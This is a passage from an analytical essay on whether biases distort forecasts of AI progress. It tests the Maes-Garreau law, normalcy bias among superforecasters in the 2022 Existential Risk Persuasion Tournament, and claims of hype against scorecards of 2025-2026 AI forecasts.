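*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the strong version on a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, the earliest from 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected the statements from the literature, and 95 of them indicated when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range and his own judgment when someone wrote "during this century". He and Kaj Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the 95. Only 12 of those 55 predictions (22%) put human-level AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death.

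Sotala had made a similar calculation earlier that year, counting each person once and assuming a life of 80 years (or the person's current age, if they were already older). This left 37 people, and Armstrong reported in *AI timeline predictions* that six of them (16%) predicted AI within five years of their expected death. The predictions ranged from 41 years before the expected death to 184 years after it. The median was two years after it, which fits the law closely, but 18 people's predictions were 20 years or more away from their expected death.

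These predictions do not cluster around the time of death either. Twenty-four of the 37 fell between 28 years before the expected death and 20 years after it. Six of those 24 were within five years of the expected death, and an even spread over the whole period would put five or six there by chance.

*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, took another approach to the same database by calculating the correlation between predictors' ages and the time they expected AI to take. The correlation was −0.017, so older people expected AI very slightly sooner. The strong version, which implies a correlation near −1, is clearly wrong about these predictors. Age could still have a modest effect. In a sample of 55, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.27 in either direction, so a real correlation of −0.2 might go unnoticed. Correlations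 are also sensitive to extreme values, and a few people in this database gave very late dates.

### Testing the weak version

Sotala also counted how many predictions would come due within the predictor's lifetime, again assuming a life of 80 years. Of 65 predictions, 31 would. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, the figure was 19 of 46. The count is slightly biased against the law because it includes some people of unknown age whose dates were so late that they would obviously be dead by then, but leaves out people of unknown age who gave earlier dates, since nobody could tell whether they would live that long. In Sotala's other calculation, 18 of the 37 people, or about half, predicted human-level AI at or before their expected death, which is short of the "most" in Kelly's law.

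Half is still a lot of people, but a habit of predicting AI in about 20 years would explain them more simply than the fear of death. Of the 95 timeline predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common and more cynical account of this habit, that a date about 20 years away makes the predictor's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during the predictor's career. That is another accusation of bias, and the clustering alone doesn't establish it. But if people of all ages tend to say "about 20 years", the young will usually expect to see AI and the old will not, whatever either group wishes. In Sotala's data, younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes. If people chose dates out of a wish to survive, those in their seventies should have chosen earlier ones.

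### Who would have to have the wish

Human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from death, as AI Impacts points out, though uploading would and the Singularity might. Maes's colleagues had connected AI to survival by assuming that a superhuman AI would promptly invent uploading, but a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI need not assume that. The law may therefore hold only for people who expect AI to make them immortal. Neither Armstrong and Sotala nor AI Impacts tested that group separately.

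A small group like this would be hard to detect in the combined data. If one forecaster in ten always dated AI to the end of their own life, and 15% of the others came within five years of it by coincidence, the share within five years would be 23.5% instead of 15%, or about 13 people in a sample of 55 instead of 8. Armstrong and Sotala found 12, but coincidence alone would produce 12 or more about one time in nine. Their test can reject the claim that most forecasters predict AI just in time to save themselves, but it can't show whether a few do.

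The database also contains only statements that people chose to make in public. A reader commenting on *AI timeline predictions* observed that people who expect AI soon are more likely to think AI dates are worth discussing. Someone who expects it in 300 years has little reason to write an article about it. Short waits are therefore overrepresented in the database, which makes the weak version of the law look better supported than it is. Maes's survey had the same problem because it only covered people who had publicly predicted uploading.

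### What surveys show about age

Surveying people who have not volunteered an opinion reduces this problem. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, full results published in 2025). Researchers' years in the field had no significant effect on when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task. However, years in the field are only a rough substitute for age, and this comparison included only about 200 people.

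*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) recorded age directly. It asked 1,026 Swedish adults in 2024 whether they expected each of six possible effects of AI and, if so, when. Older people expected both uncontrollable superintelligence (correlation −0.19) and a large rise in unemployment (−0.13) sooner than younger people did. For major medical breakthroughs, the correlation was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, even though this was by far the most widely expected effect.

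This is roughly the opposite of what a wish to survive should produce. A medical breakthrough is the only event on the list that could plainly prolong an old person's life, and hardly anyone hopes to see a superintelligence escape human control. The pattern fits Kelly's other explanation, the failure of imagination, somewhat better. But the correlations are all weak, and the differences between them may be partly due to chance. Older respondents also rated their knowledge of AI lower, and people who rated their knowledge lower tended to expect superintelligence sooner, so age may not be the whole cause. The survey can't test the strong version of the law on young people, because its last option was "more than 20 years". A 30-year-old who expects superintelligence in 25 years and one who expects it in 50 would give the same answer.

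### Do people who expect good AI expect it sooner?

AI Impacts proposed another test that does not depend on anyone hoping for immortality. If wishful thinking strongly affects forecasts, people who believe human-level AI will be good for society should expect it sooner.

The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues offers a hint that wishful thinking alone doesn't explain early forecasts. Researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected machines to surpass humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. They were also more hopeful, as wishful thinking would predict, giving a median probability of 15% to an extremely good long-run outcome, compared with 10% among researchers educated in North America. But when asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, they gave a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% among those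 educated in North America or Europe. Wishful thinking would not be expected to raise that estimate.

Comparing individuals would be a much better test than comparing regions, and the same survey would allow it. About 1,700 of the researchers gave usable forecasts of when machines would surpass humans at every task, nearly all participants also gave probabilities for good and bad outcomes, and the anonymized answers are public. The test should compare only people who were asked the question in the same form, because researchers who gave the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

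Other beliefs could still skew the result in either direction. Many concerned people think that if AI comes soon, nobody will have had time to make it safe. That belief links early dates with bad outcomes, and could hide an equally strong tendency among hopeful people to predict AI early. Conversely, someone impressed by current systems might conclude, without any wishful thinking, that human-level AI is both close and likely to be useful.

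The Swedish answers give some evidence against a large effect. Respondents who expected improvements in living standards soon also tended to expect mass unemployment soon, with a correlation of 0.59. Wishful thinking would instead lead people to expect the improvements sooner and the unemployment later. Respondents' dates seem to depend more on how fast they think AI is progressing than on whether they would welcome the result, although some may just have ticked similar boxes throughout.

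### A mistake in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's paper also concluded, separately from the question of age, that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive, because 62 predictions by experts looked almost the same as 33 by non-experts. That conclusion turned out to rest on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts then looked at the public dataset and found no column that divided people into experts and non-experts.

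The dataset did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction. One of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to mean either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this label. The paper therefore counted experts as non-experts when they supported a prediction with a model or an argument. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared as both experts and non-experts, so the paper had partly compared people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

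The mistake doesn't affect the age test, which didn't use that column, or the combined count of expert and non-expert predictions that fall 16 to 25 years ahead. But anyone who cited the paper to accuse AI experts of guessing like amateurs had no evidence for that accusation. Grace could find the error only because the data were public, whereas nobody will ever be able to check Maes's survey this way.

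Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups defined by AI Impacts. Of the predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks), 54% put it 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% among those working on general intelligence. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People who expect general intelligence soon also have more reason to work on it, so the apparent differences between the groups don't show that the work makes people optimistic.

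## Do skeptics assume that little will change? The 2022 forecasting tournament

Critics invoke the Maes–Garreau law to accuse enthusiasts of expecting AI too soon. Skeptics face roughly the opposite accusation, that they give AI catastrophe a low probability because of normalcy bias. If this is right, skeptics should underestimate the speed of AI progress more than other people do. They should also underestimate change in fields unrelated to AI, since normalcy bias is supposed to be a general attitude toward change.

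The prediction about other fields matters most. People who know little about AI may be surprised by its progress without being biased, but that ignorance would not lead them to underestimate progress in renewable energy. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked the same people about both AI and renewable energy.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, and forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made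 up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and could win cash if their teammates found the explanations useful.

Everyone estimated the chances of several catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI progress, and could answer the rest if they liked.

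According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The superforecasters can therefore stand in loosely for skeptics, and the AI experts for concerned people. However, many concerned people would find 3% very low, and both groups included people who disagreed with their group's median.

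Neither group was a representative sample. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If other superforecasters felt the same way, the people most likely to have normalcy bias didn't take part either. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. They also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

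### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Four of the AI results surprised most participants. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

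| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% probability, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters therefore underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, as we would expect if the accusation of normalcy bias were true.

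The percentages make both groups look somewhat worse than they were. The questions asked for a score or a year, and the percentages are presumably the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give such results 50% on average, not 100%, because results should fall above the middle of the forecast as often as below it. By that standard, the experts did very well on QuALITY and were moderately low on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters were low on everything, and the Olympiad result was far outside what they expected.

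Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran an earlier series of contests on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. In the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated than before, but superforecasters still expected too little progress. This reflects worse on superforecasters than the 2022 tournament does, because they had already seen one year of results that were higher than they expected.

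However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), another review, says that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. The sentence it quotes from Steinhardt as support compares actual progress with forecasters' expectations but doesn't mention experts. The two reviews may also be describing different years, since the experts' forecasts improved. Either way, the contests don't establish that superforecasters are always more surprised than experts.

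### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the rule that nothing happens

Superforecasters expected more change than occurred on the tournament's questions about climate technology, which is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate change. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air to remove 0.32 million tons in 2024, which was 32 times the 0.01 million tons the machines removed.

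The experts made the same mistakes, but larger ones, expecting hydrogen at $3.50 and 0.60 million tons of captured carbon dioxide. In all six cases, superforecasters expected less change than experts did. This made them less accurate than the experts on the four AI questions and more accurate on the two about hydrogen and carbon capture.

An accuser might take this as support, because superforecasters do seem more conservative than experts about technology in general. But their conservatism isn't an error if the experts expect too much. One could as easily accuse the experts of enthusiasm, since people who think a technology has a great future have more reason to become experts on it. In 2022, this would have made AI experts look farsighted and climate experts look naive. Six results are too few to show which accusation is right, and both may be partly true.

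The institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of them. This is an odd result if forecasters suffer from normalcy bias, because someone with a strong normalcy bias would roughly follow the no-change rule and get about the same score. Participants departed from the rule, and on balance this did not improve their scores. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favored the no-change rule. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend algorithm.

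The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well across all the resolved questions. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate one, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and the difference could easily be due to chance. (Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations behind, at about the 3rd percentile.) If superforecasters had a serious and general bias against change, it didn't make them noticeably less accurate than the experts overall.

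Their estimates of other dangers do not suggest complacency either. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would do it, though nothing on that scale has happened in living memory. Superforecasters and experts gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there are millions of years of data. Karger had wondered whether experts would be more worried about everything, and took this agreement as evidence that they were not.

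### Less knowledge, base rates and bad luck

The simplest explanation other than normalcy bias is that superforecasters knew less about AI than specialists did. Most of them earned the title by forecasting elections, protests and commodity prices over a year or two. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI. People with general forecasting skill but little specialist knowledge should do worse than specialists on AI and about as well on other subjects, which is roughly what happened.

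Specialist knowledge doesn't always improve forecasts, though. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Presumably the specialists knew something useful about nuclear programs. Normalcy bias would be a strange explanation, because generalists would need to have had it about nuclear weapons but not about borders.

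Ignorance cannot fully explain the AI results, because AI experts also expected too little. But it removes most of the support that those results gave to the charge of normalcy bias. If a forecaster who knew little about AI would have given the same low probabilities as one with normalcy bias, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, however badly the forecaster did. To separate them, a researcher could compare superforecasters who followed AI closely in 2022 with those who did not. If ignorance was the cause, the well-informed ones should have forecast about as well as the experts.

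Another possibility is that superforecasters relied on base rates, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. In most fields, most predicted upheavals don't happen when predicted, so forecasters who assume they won't usually do well. Suppose a tournament has 20 questions about dramatic changes, and only one of them happens. A forecaster who gave each change a 5% chance has a Brier score of (19 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 20 = 0.0475. A forecaster who gave each a 25% chance scores (19 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) / 20 = 0.0875, nearly twice as bad. But the second forecaster looks much better on the one change that happened, so an accuser who collects only the upheavals that skeptics missed will find normalcy bias even in people who don't have it.

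Superforecasters did have a base rate in mind for AI. Hadshar lists the poor record of earlier forecasts among the arguments that teams gave against the arrival of advanced AI. The argument is reasonable, since many people from the 1950s onward had predicted human-level AI in about 20 years. It failed in this case because those forecasts were about human-level AI, while the tournament's questions were about benchmark scores, where progress had recently been quick. Participants on the other side also made this point. A person can mistakenly apply a sensible rule to the wrong set of cases without any attachment to the status quo.

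Bad luck is hard to rule out entirely, since events with a 2.3% probability happen about once in 43 tries. It is a less plausible explanation for all four AI surprises if they count as separate surprises than if they count as one.

### How much four related surprises are worth

Suppose first that the four results were independent, so that learning one would tell a forecaster nothing about the others. The probability that all four would happen is then the product of the separate probabilities. For the domain experts it is

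0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020,

or about 1 in 500. For the superforecasters it is

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031,

or about 1 in 32,000. Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' forecasts. Nobody could put that down to luck.

But the four results were not independent. Language models trained with more computing power and better methods did well on mathematics, exam questions and long texts alike. Suppose, at the other extreme, that the overall speed of AI progress alone determined all four results, and that each result required progress to reach a certain speed. Both groups considered the Olympiad gold the least likely of the four, so it required the fastest progress. Progress fast enough for the gold medal would then also be fast enough for the three benchmark scores. The probability of all four results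 would therefore equal the probability of the gold medal, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The ratio would be about 3.7 to 1 instead of 65 to 1.

The true ratio is probably somewhere in between. If one cause drove the two mathematics results and a separate cause drove the MMLU and QuALITY results, each pair counts as one event, with the probability of its less likely result. The ratio is then (0.086 × 0.25) / (0.023 × 0.072), or about 13 to 1.

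A reader who began with no opinion about which group understood AI progress better should end up 98% confident in the experts at 65 to 1, about 93% at 13 to 1, and only 79% at 3.7 to 1. Even 79% is a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks, but it is far from proof that something is wrong with superforecasters.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it uses group averages as if each group were one person. Suppose half the members of a group give 40% to each of two independent events and the other half give 0%. The group's average for each event is 20%, and multiplying the averages gives 4% for both events together. But the members' own probabilities for both events are 16% and 0%, which average 8%. A proper calculation would multiply each participant's forecasts separately. It would also have to account for how strongly each participant thought the results were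 connected, and nobody asked participants about that.

A group's forecasts on four related questions are weak evidence about a person's character, because a forecaster could have missed all four through one wrong assumption about spending. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while the tournament's experts, including those who didn't specialize in AI, expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI put the growth rate between 34% and 91.4%. At 10% a year, a budget grows by a third in three years, and at 60% it quadruples. A forecaster who used the lower rate would expect weaker models, and would therefore give low probabilities to good results on every benchmark.

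The forecaster might have chosen the lower rate because of normalcy bias, because they had not looked up what AI companies were spending, or because they reasonably thought investors would lose patience. The benchmark results are the same in each case, so they can't show which reason applied. A person's character should show up over many unrelated questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, an analysis of forecasting competitions, found that psychological measures help predict who will be accurate when little is known about their past performance, but that past performance becomes the better guide as more of it accumulates. Someone who wants to judge superforecasters by their results should wait for more results, preferably on several different subjects.

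### Did skeptics expect slower AI?

Comparing participants who gave AI catastrophe a high probability with those who gave it a low one is a more direct way to learn about skeptics than comparing superforecasters with experts. Before any forecasts were scored, the institute compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. According to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the two groups' median forecasts on the short-run questions were surprisingly similar.

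This is a more serious problem for the charge than hydrogen or carbon capture. If skeptics doubt that AI will be catastrophic because they assume that little will change, they should also have expected AI to change less over the next two years, but on the whole they did not. This finding can be consistent with the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on MATH and the Olympiad. AI experts were a small part of the sample, with only about 30 answering the questions on AI risk, so they could have been better informed about benchmarks even if there was little link between benchmark and risk forecasts among participants in general.

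Superforecasters also expected AI to advance. They expected a system with a long list of advanced abilities by 2060, while experts expected it by 2046. They thought AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2050, 12 years later than experts did. Karger considered these differences fairly small compared with the disagreement about risk. The superforecasters' dates may still be too late, but it is hard to say that people who expect AI to write bestsellers within 30 years assume little will change.

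After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. If skeptics gave low estimates of extinction mainly because they did not expect such a change, assuming it should bring their estimates close to those of the experts. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The 0.225% is for extinction caused by AI and the 1% is for extinction from any cause, so they are not strictly comparable.) Among about two dozen domain experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times after it, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once the technology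 existed.

An accuser can reply that normalcy bias enters at this later point, and that superforecasters accept that advanced AI is coming but can't imagine that laws, governments and economies will fail to cope with it. There is some support for this. When the institute asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100, AI experts gave a 25% chance and superforecasters only 2% to 3%, one of the largest disagreements outside the risk questions. The accuser may turn out to be right about the economy, but can no longer use the benchmark results as evidence, because those concern advances in AI, which the revised charge says superforecasters accept. Testing the revised charge would require resolved forecasts about how institutions respond to AI, such as whether a proposed regulation passes or how many firms in an industry adopt a new system.

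Participants who gave higher probabilities to AI catastrophe also tended to give higher ones to pandemics and nuclear war. This correlation is equally consistent with skeptics generally expecting the world to muddle through and with concerned people generally expecting that it won't, and it doesn't show which group is mistaken.

Some of the difference may come from how people turn "very unlikely" into a number. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between the superforecasters and the experts. It then gave them a list of events with known low probabilities for comparison and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Karger did not think either number was right, and the effect is probably smaller in people who work with probabilities. Still, the tenfold gap between 0.3% and 3% is much smaller than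 this drop, which happened without anyone learning anything new about AI.

### Track records and the year 2100

Both sides appeal to track records. Skeptics can argue that superforecasters are the most reliable forecasters anyone has found, and that others should worry less because superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.38%. Concerned people can answer that superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI winning Olympiad gold by the question's deadline, and that their extinction estimate is likely to be just as far off. Both arguments assume that accuracy over the next few years predicts accuracy over the next 75.

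The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a connection by dividing participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions. The most accurate group was not consistently more or less worried about long-term risks than the least accurate group. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, for AI as well as for other dangers, and none was statistically significant.

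Good forecasters in this tournament were no more skeptical than bad ones, so a skeptic can't argue that good forecasters recognize that the fear of AI is unfounded. A concerned person also can't use the tournament to argue that the people who were wrong about AI benchmarks were the ones who dismissed the risk. That argument requires individuals who did worse on the benchmarks to have been less worried. Superforecasters as a group did worse and were less worried, but a difference between two groups may have many causes.

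The absence of a correlation is less informative than it sounds. Participants' accuracy scores came from at most 38 questions, many of them related, so the scores contain a lot of luck, which can hide a real correlation. The questions also covered bioweapons and hydrogen, which may have little to do with judgment about AI. Because worried and unworried participants had made such similar short-run forecasts, the results could hardly have favored either side. Karger predicted in 2024 that the scoring would be "muddled" for this reason, and called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to settle who was right.

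Before any events could be scored, skeptics could cite how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. The institute had asked for these predictions as well as forecasts of the events, and rewarded participants who made them accurately. The best predictors gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but this top fifth consisted of five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting the views of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. Skill at predicting colleagues' views may be a sign of good judgment, but participants who were more accurate on the questions with known answers did not tend to give lower estimates of risk.

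People concerned about AI risk also point to successful forecasters who share their view. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement mentioned the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd, which had both done very well in a public contest and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader added that the sample was tiny and that people in these communities influence one another. Such examples are weak evidence, because anyone can find a few successful forecasters who agree with them if there are enough to choose from.

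The tournament's organizers have themselves made a charge of bias, against the participants most convinced of AI risk. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that these participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The paper suggests that they looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when there was no prospect of "embarrassing accuracy feedback".

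This is plausible, because people do say bolder things when nobody can check them. But a sincere and careful person who expects AI to become dangerous only when it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The theory of AI risk implies this pattern, whether or not the theory is true. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of bias among the concerned, for the same reason that the missed benchmarks are weak evidence of bias among skeptics.

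More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. The superforecasters would need about 25 independent results of that size to offset one 9-to-1 result against them.

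## Do AI companies and enthusiasts exaggerate? Scoring the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Skeptics often attribute high forecasts about AI to hype. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by that year. He opened with the opinions of AI company leaders, which one reader thought was a weak start. The reader commented that company heads are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines because their investors practically require it, and that nobody takes tobacco executives seriously on the safety of tobacco.

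If the reader is right, most events that company leaders predict should happen later than the leaders say. An honest enthusiast could make the same mistake, but the charge also implies that the error grows with the forecaster's stake. A founder with billions of dollars in shares should be further off than an employee, and an employee further off than an academic with no shares. The same person should also be more optimistic in public than they are in private or when they have something to lose by being wrong.

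### Seventy years of hype

The charge is persuasive largely because many people believe that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines since the 1950s. Muehlhauser (2016) checked this for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by finding the original sources of many old predictions. Some were as bad as their reputation. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

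People have exaggerated other famous predictions when repeating them. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable. It gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald", for example.

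A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence than quotations, because nobody chose the answers for being memorable. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected to wait more than 20 years, even though the survey took place near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype. Still, about 59% wrongly expected human-level AI by 2022. As a group, the researchers were too optimistic, but much less so than the quotations suggest.

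After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from these failures. The next wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The record therefore consists mostly of one generation's mistakes, which provide little evidence for how to correct forecasts made in 2025.

### Todd's scorecard

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers as well. He also looked at a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the scenario *AI 2027*, and statements by company leaders.

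| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
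| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panelist missed by more than he did. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, "and only a little". Todd suggests readers could have corrected for this by assuming that whatever a leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

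The mathematics result was the biggest surprise. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", a clear accusation of exaggeration that turned out to be wrong.

Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes in his forecasting method. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% tends to take about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who made these mistakes would have repeatedly underestimated AI, whatever their temperament.

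Todd has an interest in the verdict, because many people had accused his 2025 article of falling for company hype. He reports his own misses openly, but he chose which forecasts to score, and most of them concern benchmarks and revenue, where growth has been fastest. On the wider economy, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. The benchmark results are related, so the table contains fewer separate surprises than it appears to. The scorecard also covers a single period of unusually fast progress, and a similar exercise on the forecasts of the 1960s would have produced a very different result.

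### One hit out of five

Choosing different forecasts can produce the opposite verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had outcomes. Only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four had failed: Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would become obsolete, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

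Predictions that make headlines are a poor sample for measuring hype. Suppose that five company leaders independently guess the date of a milestone, and that their guesses follow a bell curve centered on the right date with a standard deviation of one year. None of them is biased, but the earliest guess, which is the one that makes headlines, will on average be about 1.2 years too early.

Scoring claims that AI will do something by a certain date adds to the problem, because it can reveal excessive optimism but hardly any excessive caution. If someone says that AI will do something by 2025 and it happens in 2022, the prediction counts as a hit, although it was three years too slow. If it happens in early 2026, the prediction counts as a miss, just as if it had never happened. It helps to include predictions that something will not happen. *2025 in AI predictions* does this, and marks Marcus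 as correct for predicting in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

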